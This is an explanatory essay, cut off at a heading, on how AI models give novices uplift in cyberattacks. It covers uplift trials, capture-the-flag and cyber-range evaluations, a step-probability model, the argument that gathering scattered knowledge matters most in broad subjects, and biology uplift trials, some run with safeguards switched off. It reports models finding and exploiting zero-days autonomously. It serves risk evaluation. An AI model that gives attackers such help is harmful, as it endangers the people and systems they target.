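# How AI Changes What Novices Can Do in Cyberattacks, and Why a Broad Subject May Matter More Than a Narrow One

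## What uplift means and what breaking into software requires

Breaking into a computer system used to take either skill or a tool that somebody skilled had written. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now help people by explaining technical subjects and writing code. A model that works as an agent can also run commands and act on the results. Governments and AI companies want to know how much more a novice, someone without cybersecurity training, can do with such a model than without one. Researchers call that difference uplift. One argument holds that novices should gain most in a broad subject, because much of what a model does for them is collation, which means finding, selecting, ordering and explaining information that is already public but scattered.

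### Measuring help

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift studies as studies that measure how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task relative to a control group that works without it. Uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups, so it depends on the control group the researcher chooses.

In an invented example, 30 in 100 novices finish a practice attack with the newest chatbot and 5 in 100 finish with no help, so the uplift is 25 percentage points. But no real attacker works without any help. The same chatbot adds only 10 points if 20 in 100 novices finish with a search engine, and 3 points if 27 in 100 finish with last year's chatbot.

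These answers are all valid, but they serve different purposes. A government asking how AI as a whole has changed the threat needs the comparison with the search engine. A company deciding whether to release a new model will find the comparison with last year's model more useful, because attackers already have that one. But a long run of 3-point steps adds up to a large change that no single comparison with the previous model reveals. One of the 16 experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Studies also give their control groups different resources. Some allow only basic internet search, while others add human experts or other software.

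Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next, without measuring human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, is stricter. It reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task, so an improvement that falls short of competence would not count. For judging misuse, the sensible meaning is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

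The same result can also look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. A rise from 20 to 30 percent is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 times the original rate. A rise from 1 to 3 percent is only 2 points, but it triples the rate. The ratio doesn't show how many people succeed, and it is undefined when nobody in the control group does. A difference in points can mislead too, because 2 points sounds small but means 20,000 more successes across a million attempts.

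Published figures include both ratios and percentage-point gains. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with a result of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. That ratio alone could describe a rise from 1 to 2.5 percent or from 30 to 76 percent. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial on practice attacks, using percentage points for completion and ratios for speed. Completion of the easiest attack rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, and the speed ratios were 2.2 and 1.4, respectively. Few of these results were statistically significant.

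### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, which is a correction that owners install. The flaw then usually becomes public, and somebody often publishes an exploit for it. A patch protects only the machines that have it, so attackers can keep using a known flaw long after the patch is released.

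A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites IBM's estimate that 11 percent of data breaches in one year involved zero-days. An attacker using a known flaw needs to find and understand what others have written about it, whereas one who wants a zero-day has to discover it or buy it from someone who has. *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes both discovering and buying zero-days as common practice among advanced, long-running attack groups.

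That used to put zero-days out of a novice's reach, but the barrier is weaker now. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. An attacker with access to such a model no longer needs rare skill to obtain a zero-day.

An attack can draw on knowledge of computer networks, operating systems, programming languages, web applications, databases, cryptography and the monitoring that defenders use. It also draws on knowledge of the particular product being attacked, including its version and configuration. Few people know all of this. *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, a report from Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, says that only two teams solved every challenge in the company's 2024 contest for businesses. It adds that a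 team can dominate several categories and still get stuck on one that none of its members know.

Some of the knowledge attackers need is not public, so collating published sources cannot supply it. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, require deep knowledge of the specific target's operations.

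### Attackers who used other people's tools

Long before chatbots, many attackers managed with very little of this knowledge. Security professionals use the term "script kiddies" for unskilled people who launch attacks with programs that others wrote. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2000) describes someone "looking for the easy kill", with a few exploits and no particular victim in mind. A few script kiddies were advanced users who built their own tools, while others knew little more than how to start a program.

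Attackers could get by with such ignorance because they chose targets at random. Someone who doesn't understand a tool can't tell whether it failed because the owner had installed the patch, because it was made for a different version of the software, or because they set it up wrong, so they can't fix it or choose a better one. This hardly matters if any victim will do, since they can try another machine, but it ends an attempt to get into one particular company.

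Criminals built a trade around that weakness. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how they first sold tools that were hard to use, then sold help with configuring and operating them, and eventually found it more profitable to sell the finished service, a model known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Groups now specialise in different parts of a crime, and a customer can buy a result without learning how to produce it.

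The UK National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, judged it almost certain that for-hire tools and step-by-step videos had lowered the barrier to entry for teenagers. They typically bought denial-of-service attacks, which knock an opponent offline by flooding their connection with traffic and require no break-in. The report called network intrusion a "marked step-up" that required an interest in computing and a desire to learn. Of 67 young people in the denial-of-service incidents that the agency researched, eight went on to more serious cyber offences. Lack of skill does not fully explain why the other 59 did not, because most young offenders at this level stop after the police contact them or when they leave the social circle that encouraged them. Still, the figure is consistent with the idea that ready-made tools lead many people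 to try simple attacks but few of them move on to harder ones.

Even without AI, a would-be attacker can use search engines, free programs and instructional videos, and can turn to sellers who answer customers' questions. A trial that gives its control group only a search engine may therefore set the baseline too low and credit AI with help that novices could already get elsewhere.

### The Atlantic Council's division of the problem

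Hamin and Scott's report is a useful record of AI's role in hacking shortly after chatbots arrived. They merged the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, into five phases. For each phase, they asked separately whether AI made sophisticated attackers better and whether it let new people in. Better sophisticated attackers could make state espionage more effective, while new attackers could launch many more mediocre attacks.

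| Phase | What the attacker is doing | Help for unskilled users, as Hamin and Scott judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collecting information about possible targets | Likely, mainly in speed and scale |
| Gaining access | Getting a first foothold, by deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw | Likely for deceptive messages, modest for simple exploits of known flaws |
| Escalation and movement | Acquiring wider permissions and reaching other systems | Slight |
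| Impact | Carrying out the purpose of the attack, such as stealing or locking files | Modest at most, partly because users had to know what to ask for |
| Evading defences | Staying unnoticed | Too early to claim |

They also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking games, using either ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or Google and other web resources. ChatGPT was quicker for producing and explaining a single command. It was less useful on open-ended problems, and beginners found its errors hard to catch. It once returned a 30-character answer with 25 characters correct, including those at the beginning and end, where a person would be most likely to check. One participant spent more than an hour following a wrong value. Another found the puzzles much easier with ChatGPT but had a better understanding of what they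 were doing when they used Google.

Four people are too few to establish a rate, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The judgements in the table are also dated. Defense One (2026) reports research by the security company Check Point that found attackers using AI in some form at every stage of an attack, sometimes to carry out thousands of commands with less human direction than before. A company executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking. AI use at every stage also does not mean that the attackers were novices. Hamin and Scott's two questions remain separate, and evidence on skilled attackers does not establish how AI affects beginners.

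### What the tests measure

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a practice system with a hidden string of text, the flag, that a player can obtain only by breaking in. Developers like CTFs because they are simple to score. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's testers gave their model forty public challenges and measured how often it produced the flag in a single response. A CTF shows whether a player can solve a contained problem, but Ghanem (2025) objects in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such exercises lack realism and complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

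UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a player can attempt a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. The steps form an attack chain, meaning that all of them must succeed for the attack to reach its goal. A player who has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right and cannot retry would complete all 32 about 3 percent of the time. A range therefore tests persistence and recovery from mistakes much more than a single CTF problem does. UK AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts, so results can still overstate what an attacker could do against a defended network.

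CTFs and ranges can test a person or a model. Researchers need a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to AI at random, to find out how much a model helps a person. Random assignment spreads talent and experience roughly evenly between the groups, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the AI. In practice, the control group can cheat by opening a chatbot, participants with AI may not know how to use it well, and actual criminals, the people of most interest, do not sign up.

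Small samples are another problem. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had 110 participants. If 55 people had AI and 55 did not, and 30 percent of the first group succeeded compared with 20 percent of the second, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about a 6-point drop to a 26-point gain. A trial of this size could easily miss a very important effect, so finding no significant uplift is much weaker than finding that there is no uplift.

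A model's own score cannot replace such a trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet it remained unclear whether a novice could use AI to do the laboratory work. The gap between what a model can do and what a novice can do with it is clearest when everyone is tested on the same tasks, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does with experts, novices alone, models alone and novices with models. Suppose, to extend the invented case, that the chatbot alone would finish 60 percent of the practice attacks, novices with the chatbot 30 percent and novices with a search engine 20 percent. The chatbot adds 10 points to what novices can do, but they still score 30 points below the chatbot alone because they ask the wrong question, give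 up early or fail to notice a bad answer. An agent narrows that gap by doing the work itself. If the person only has to name a goal and wait, the model's own score becomes a much better guide to what that person can achieve.

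## Why gathering scattered knowledge should help novices most in a broad subject

Most of what an attacker needs to exploit a known flaw is already public. The collation argument is that a chatbot could still help a lot by repeating only public information, because that information can be hard to gather. How hard depends on how many places it is scattered across and who is gathering it.

Here, a subject is broad if it draws on many fields and no single text covers it, and narrow if one good text contains most of what can be written down about it. Breadth is different from difficulty. Piano tuning is narrow, but a beginner with an excellent manual will still tune badly for a long time. Moving to another country is broad because it involves visas, tax, pensions, tenancy law and schools, but none of these takes much talent.

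### The argument in premises

1. An attack on a computer system needs many pieces of knowledge from different fields, and most of them are public.
2. In a broad subject, the pieces lie in many sources that different people wrote for different readers. In a narrow subject, one text has already brought them together.
3. Bringing the pieces together takes work, and that work costs a novice more than an expert.
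4. A language model can do most of the work cheaply, and accurately enough for a novice to use the result.
5. What stops most novices is missing knowledge, rather than a lack of equipment, practice or nerve.

If all five hold, AI should help novices more in a broad subject than in a narrow one. Within a broad subject, it should also help novices more than experts, a pattern known as skill-levelling. Either conclusion can be true without the other. For example, if experts saved as much effort as novices, there would be no skill-levelling, but novices could still gain more from AI in hacking than in a narrower field.

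### What collation consists of

Gathering scattered knowledge starts with finding it, and finding it with a search engine requires knowing the right words. Someone moving abroad who has never heard of a double-taxation treaty won't search for one. This is harder in a broad subject than in a narrow one, because each field has its own vocabulary and the words from one are often little use in the next. An expert already knows many of the words and, when they don't know one, can guess what sort of thing must exist.

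The reader then has to choose among the search results, some of which are wrong or apply only to an older version of the software. Suppose a task needs eight pieces of advice, and each search produces five plausible candidates, of which one is correct. A novice who can test each piece separately needs at most 40 tries, but one who can test only the finished whole faces 390,625 combinations. An expert has fewer to test because they can reject most of the candidates on sight.

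Gathered material must also be translated to the novice's level, because people who write for practitioners leave out what practitioners already know. A good introductory text starts at the beginning, but eight specialist sources may each start somewhere in the middle, and the novice then has to find the missing background for each one. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical review of the evidence on AI and bioterrorism by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), quotes an earlier paper, according to which language models, unlike search engines, can combine sources and present information in a way that "builds on the existing knowledge of the user".

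Working out the right order of steps gets harder faster than the number of topics grows, because any two topics may affect each other. Three topics make three pairs, and ten make 45. For example, a newcomer to a country may need an address to open a bank account and a bank account to rent a home. The bank's and landlord's guides each cover their own requirements, so the newcomer has to work out how to satisfy both.

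That example also shows that gaps appear where fields meet, because specialists tend to write mostly about the middle of their own field. A model that fills such a gap by connecting two published facts is still collating, which is all the argument requires. Claude Mythos's discovery of zero-days went further, because it involved working out something nobody had published.

When a narrow topic has a good text, its writer has already done all of this work. A chatbot can still explain a difficult page or answer a question about it, but the reader already has most of what writing can provide.

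### The dispute over releasing model weights

Much of the early debate about collation concerned biology, particularly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked whether such models would help people obtain pandemic viruses. They held a hackathon in which people with some training in biology questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The researchers then scored the chat logs against a checklist of the necessary information, which they had privately compiled from public sources. The participants found much, but not all, of this information.

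No control group attempted the same task with a search engine alone, so the experiment could not measure uplift. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the collation argument. The altered model was a good guide for users who could recognise and ignore its wrong answers, but novices are the least able to do that. Participants lost considerable time to invented facts.

1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that a model adds to such a danger. Under the "principle of substitution", the model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle", a lack of that information must be a significant part of what stops them. Supporters of the collation argument try to pass the substitution test. They accept that the information is available elsewhere but argue that it is not easy to get. Doing without AI may well be only a small inconvenience for a narrow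 topic with a good textbook, but a broad topic involves many small inconveniences that add up.

Readers of Gopal and colleagues' paper argued over the same point online. One commenter held that better collations of public information could substantially raise the risk in some domains, because most terrorists are not especially competent, conscientious or creative. The commenter also thought that highly educated people underestimate how hard it is for others to find and understand a scientific paper. A critic replied that even complete instructions do not give people the skill to carry them out. When he tried to teach his children to cook, even scrambled eggs took a lot of experience. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey.

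Both sides cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. It had money, motive and access to published science, yet it killed far fewer people than it intended. One side concluded that raw public information was not enough, so a better guide might make a difference, while the other concluded that information had not been the obstacle. A further comment attributed part of the failure to the attackers' nerves. We can't tell from this case which reading is right, because nobody knows what the cult would have done with a better guide.

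Incompetence doesn't always come from missing information. Militants involved in attacks in Britain and Spain got traffic tickets and travelled together during their missions. A chatbot's advice against both would have helped only if they had thought to ask for it and then followed it.

One of the paper's authors, replying to 1a3orn's essay, conceded that a search-engine control group would have made the study more rigorous. The author's main defence was that models are useful as "cheap domain experts", which can teach as well as retrieve. As a beginner in a laboratory, the author had rarely needed to ask how to hold an instrument. The author had usually asked how to check whether a step had worked, and a model could answer many of those questions. This is a good but incomplete reply to the scrambled-eggs objection. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge is advice that an experienced colleague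 could put into words but nobody has written down for this particular beginner, while the rest still takes practice.

Another reply to the essay questioned whether there are many novices whom AI would transform. Following a long series of instructions accurately is difficult, and a person who can do it can probably find the instructions without AI. If so, the people who most need AI to gather the instructions are the least able to follow them, which would shrink the effect in both broad and narrow subjects.

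1a3orn also imagined a world in which web search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could have warned that search engines made dangerous journal articles easier to find, in almost the same words that Gopal and colleagues used about language models. Few people would conclude that search should be illegal. The comparison is a fair objection to banning a technology only because it makes dangerous information easier to find. It doesn't show that language models provide no uplift, since search engines presumably helped some people find things they would otherwise have missed.

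*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023, put the chance that AI misuse would cause concrete damage by the end of 2024, such as a cyberattack costing more than $100,000, at about 65 percent, and the chance of an attack causing hundreds of deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage at about 10 percent. In the replies, a critic pointed out that anyone could already download hacking tools without a language model. The forecaster answered that attacks with AI would take less personal expertise and cost less. The near-term effect would be more attackers, but not necessarily worse attacks.

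The critic was right about the tools, but script kiddies who had them still lacked the knowledge to choose, configure and fix them. A chatbot can collate that knowledge. The forecaster also expected a statistically significant rise in ordinary cybercrime as evidence, and was slightly surprised that it had not yet appeared. In 2023 its absence was only weak evidence against the argument, because the models of the time were weak.

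The dispute over open weights continues. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), several of Silicon Valley's largest companies have signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. The essay presents the choice as one between AI that users own and AI that a company can keep criminals from using.

### A model of the steps

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step has no effect on the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the attack is then

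P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of getting the first step right, and so on. The table works this out for eight steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Person and help | Chance per step, without and with AI | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, large help | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4% | 43% | 43 | 110 |
| Novice, small help | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
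| Novice who already has a good text | 0.85 to 0.9 | 27% | 43% | 16 | 1.6 |
| Expert | 0.95 to 0.97 | 66% | 78% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Novice with one very hard step | Seven steps 0.5 to 0.9, one stays at 0.05 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 61 |

When AI gives the novice a lot of help, the result matches the collation argument's prediction. Moderate improvements at each step multiply into an enormous improvement overall, while the expert has little room to improve. A novice who already has a good text represents the case of a narrow subject. With AI, this novice reaches the same 43 percent as the novice without a text, but gains much less because the text had already provided most of the help.

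When the help is small, the expert gains more than the novice. A novice who rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per step gains 1.3 percentage points, against the expert's 12. With these numbers, the novice has to reach about 0.77 per step before gaining more than the expert. Skill-levelling therefore depends on the help being large as well as on the novice starting low. The novice's proportional gain is larger whether the help is large or small, so a researcher who reports only ratios could find skill-levelling even when nearly all the additional successful attacks come from experts.

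The very hard step illustrates the blocker principle. AI makes a novice who faces it 61 times more likely to succeed, yet 97.6 percent of attempts still fail. Even perfect help with the other seven steps would leave the chance of success at 5 percent. If the hard step takes practice or equipment that a chatbot cannot supply, collation adds few percentage points to the chance of success.

Adding steps makes an attack longer but not necessarily broader, and it does not always increase the gain from AI. With three steps, raising the novice's chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of completing the attack from 12.5 to 73 percent, a gain of 60 points. With 32 steps, as in UK AISI's range, the same improvement adds about 3 points. Breadth matters in this model only because it lowers the novice's starting chances and gives AI more to improve.

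The formula also leaves out the number of people who try. A thousand novices with a 0.4 percent chance each would produce about four successes, and two thousand with a 1.7 percent chance each would produce about 34. The earlier paper that 1a3orn quotes warns that AI assistants could make a difficult feat look achievable, encouraging more people to try. 1a3orn objects that videos, textbooks and online discussions could create the same impression. A trial that assigns everyone the same task cannot detect whether AI encourages more people to try.

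### What the independence assumption hides

People who are good at one step of an attack tend to be good at the others. Suppose half of all novices have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average per step is still 0.5, as in the table, but about 22 percent of the whole group would complete the attack without AI, instead of 0.4 percent. If AI then raised everyone to 0.9, the group's success rate would double. The table shows a hundredfold rise because it assumes that every novice starts with a 0.5 chance at every step.

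Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 0.5 chance at a step who gets three independent tries, and can tell when one has failed, has a 0.875 chance of passing it. Their chance of passing eight such steps is 34 percent, even without AI. Retrying often takes little effort in software, but a defender may notice the failures and make the later steps harder. Real attempts are also seldom fully independent, since a person who misunderstood the problem the first time may well repeat the mistake.

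Errors in a model's advice can be connected in the same way. If a chatbot gets the software version wrong at the start, everything it recommends afterwards may be wrong, however sensible each recommendation looks. Attackers also do not have to follow a fixed chain, since they can take another route, pick an easier victim or pay somebody to do a step they cannot.

### Where the argument could fail

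Experts are also novices in most of a broad subject. A specialist in web applications may know very little about industrial controllers. Suppose a specialist has a 0.95 chance of completing each of four steps in their field and a 0.6 chance of completing each of four steps outside it. They complete the whole attack 11 percent of the time. If AI raises their chance at each unfamiliar step to 0.9, they complete it 53 percent of the time. This gain of 43 points is the same as the novice's gain from large help, and the specialist ends with a higher chance of success than the novice. Breadth makes collation more valuable to both of them, so breadth alone does not produce skill-levelling.

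The specialist may also be better at using a chatbot's help. They know what a good answer looks like in one technical field, and some of that judgement applies in other fields. A novice may not know what to ask, though this is less of a problem with a chatbot than with a search engine, because the novice can describe a goal in ordinary language and ask what it involves. But if the question is vague, the chatbot can still answer a different one, and the novice may not notice.

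Checking a chatbot's answers is hard for a novice, and breadth makes it harder, because a person who has learned to spot bad advice about networks cannot necessarily spot bad advice about databases. A broader subject therefore increases both the work a chatbot can save and the number of errors its user will miss. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is wrong. Errors were a serious objection in 2023, because Llama 2 and its contemporaries made so many. The objection is weaker for a model as capable as Claude Mythos, though a novice still has to recognise the occasional mistake.

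Someone may already have collated the material on a broad subject. A good online course selects the material, puts it in order and explains it from the beginning, and 1a3orn asks whether critics of open-weight models would object to such a course too. A customer of a criminal service doesn't need to learn the subject at all. A novice with access to either has less to gain from a chatbot, however many fields the subject covers. The gain depends on how much collation remains to be done, and the subject's breadth is only a rough guide to that.

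The difference between broad and narrow subjects is easy to confuse with the difference between digital and physical work. Hacking is broad, but it also happens on a computer, where a novice can copy a command exactly, run it in seconds and paste the error message back into the chat. A beginner in a laboratory has to describe what happened in words, may wait days for a result and can ruin expensive materials. If AI turns out to help novices more with hacking than with laboratory work, the breadth of hacking could be the reason, but so could the speed and low cost of trying things on a computer. Biology as a whole is also broad, and only a particular procedure with a good published account counts as narrow.

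### What each account predicts

These objections suggest rival accounts of what limits a novice. More than one can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| What limits the novice | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered knowledge | Larger gains in broad subjects than in narrow ones of the same kind, and smaller gains once the control group has a good guide | Equal gains on broad and narrow tasks |
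| Tacit knowledge | Better written plans but little change in finished work that takes practice | Novices with a chatbot complete practical steps that defeat novices with good written instructions |
| Slow or costly feedback | Large gains wherever people can test answers quickly and cheaply, even on narrow tasks | Small gains on narrow software tasks, or large ones on slow physical work |
| Poor judgement of the model's answers | Skilled people gain at least as much as novices, mostly outside their specialism | Novices catch up with skilled people |
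| Having to do the work oneself | With an agent, a novice's success comes close to the agent's own | Skilled users get far better results from the same agent |
| Very little, because tools and guides already exist | Almost no advantage over a control group that has them | A large advantage over that control group |

A fair test of breadth would compare narrow and broad tasks within the same medium, either computer work or physical work. On a computer, researchers could compare exploiting a single type of flaw that has an excellent tutorial with carrying out an attack that crosses several fields. In physical work, they could compare tuning a piano with renovating a house. If novices gain more from AI on the broad task in both pairs, breadth is probably responsible. If they gain about equally on the two computer tasks and very little on either physical one, the medium is the better explanation.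 A hacking trial and a laboratory trial differ in both breadth and medium, so comparing them cannot show which factor explains a difference in results.

Researchers could test collation more directly by adding a third group to a hacking trial. One group would have a search engine, another a chatbot, and the third a beginner's guide in which an expert had selected, ordered and explained the public material. If the guide helped as much as the chatbot, collation would account for most of the chatbot's value. If the chatbot group still did much better, the chatbot would be giving novices something a fixed text cannot, such as a diagnosis of their own mistakes.

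## What biology trials show about narrower hazards

Two biology studies come close to fairly testing the collation argument, because each included both broad and narrow tasks. Novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the first study and on biology problems at a computer in the second. Both studies used mostly the same AI models from mid-2025. AI made no clear difference to whether novices finished the laboratory work, but it more than tripled their accuracy on the computer problems.

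### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and could read online forums but not post questions.

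Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, so they had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which together modelled a longer piece of work that worries biosecurity experts. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

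| Task | Success with AI | Success with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up in accurate measuring | 82% | 78% |
| Core task: careful handling | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: design and assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: production | 18% | 12% |
| Further measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The handling task came closest to showing a benefit, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 62 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than its significance suggests, because leaving out people who missed sessions can upset the balance that random assignment created, and the researchers tested several tasks. The AI group also finished the handling task about six days sooner.

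After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI got people further even when they didn't finish, though the 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

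The same few people tended to succeed at all three core tasks. If success on each task were independent, the rates in the table would imply that about 2 percent of the AI group and 1 percent of the internet group completed all three, but the actual rates were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to pass the handling task before they could try production, but even without the handling task, the rates would imply only 2 or 3 percent. The main result therefore depends on nine people, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change it.

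Subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the true difference between 9 points worse and 6 points better with AI, which contradicts the predicted 15-point gain. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is still consistent with the results because it falls within the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

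The result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to METR, whose researcher was a senior author of the trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. The respondents also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

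Real projects would be harder in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one process. But the trial may also understate how much AI could help someone who uses it well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Still, people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do significantly better on the handling task.

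### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for such a small effect. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish several meanings of the term: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and know-how spread among the members of a team.

Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI began to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

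The handling task fits less well. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn the technique from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it without one. Jia and colleagues argue that basic laboratory skills are a weaker barrier than many people suppose. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, but the handling result is better evidence for their view because those students had teachers and the trial's participants did not. Most participants still failed the other two core tasks, so the handling result doesn't support the same conclusion about laboratory work in general.

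*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many people failed the design-and-assembly task before manual skill mattered. The task began with choosing materials from a list and deciding how to combine them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 people raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21 percent to as much as 41 percent.

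Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The count also covers only people with AI, so it can't show that the models misled more people than web pages did. But it does show that lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. The correct choice depended on the particular materials on the list, so no published guide could have contained it. The models had to work it out, and they often got it wrong.

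The collation argument depends on a model's help being accurate enough for a novice to use, and in this task it often wasn't. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could well show more uplift, even if novices' manual skills are no better.

### Biology problems at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 participants on eight benchmarks, or sets of test problems, that required no laboratory work. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds, such as English or film, and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes per question on four of the benchmarks to 13 hours for the longest problem.

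In the study, accuracy was about 5 percent for novices without AI and a little over 17 percent for those with it, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The study describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

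Four benchmarks had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. Extra time does not explain the whole result, because novices without AI had the same time limit as those with AI and scored 5 percent.

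Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Some of the gap came from novices distrusting good answers, since those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

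Deferring to the model works well on a test where the model is usually more accurate than the novice, but it leaves the novice poorly placed to notice the model's errors. Participants with AI who said they were completely certain averaged only about 45 percent accuracy. In a laboratory, acting on one of those wrong answers can waste days.

### The benchmark that came with a reference paper

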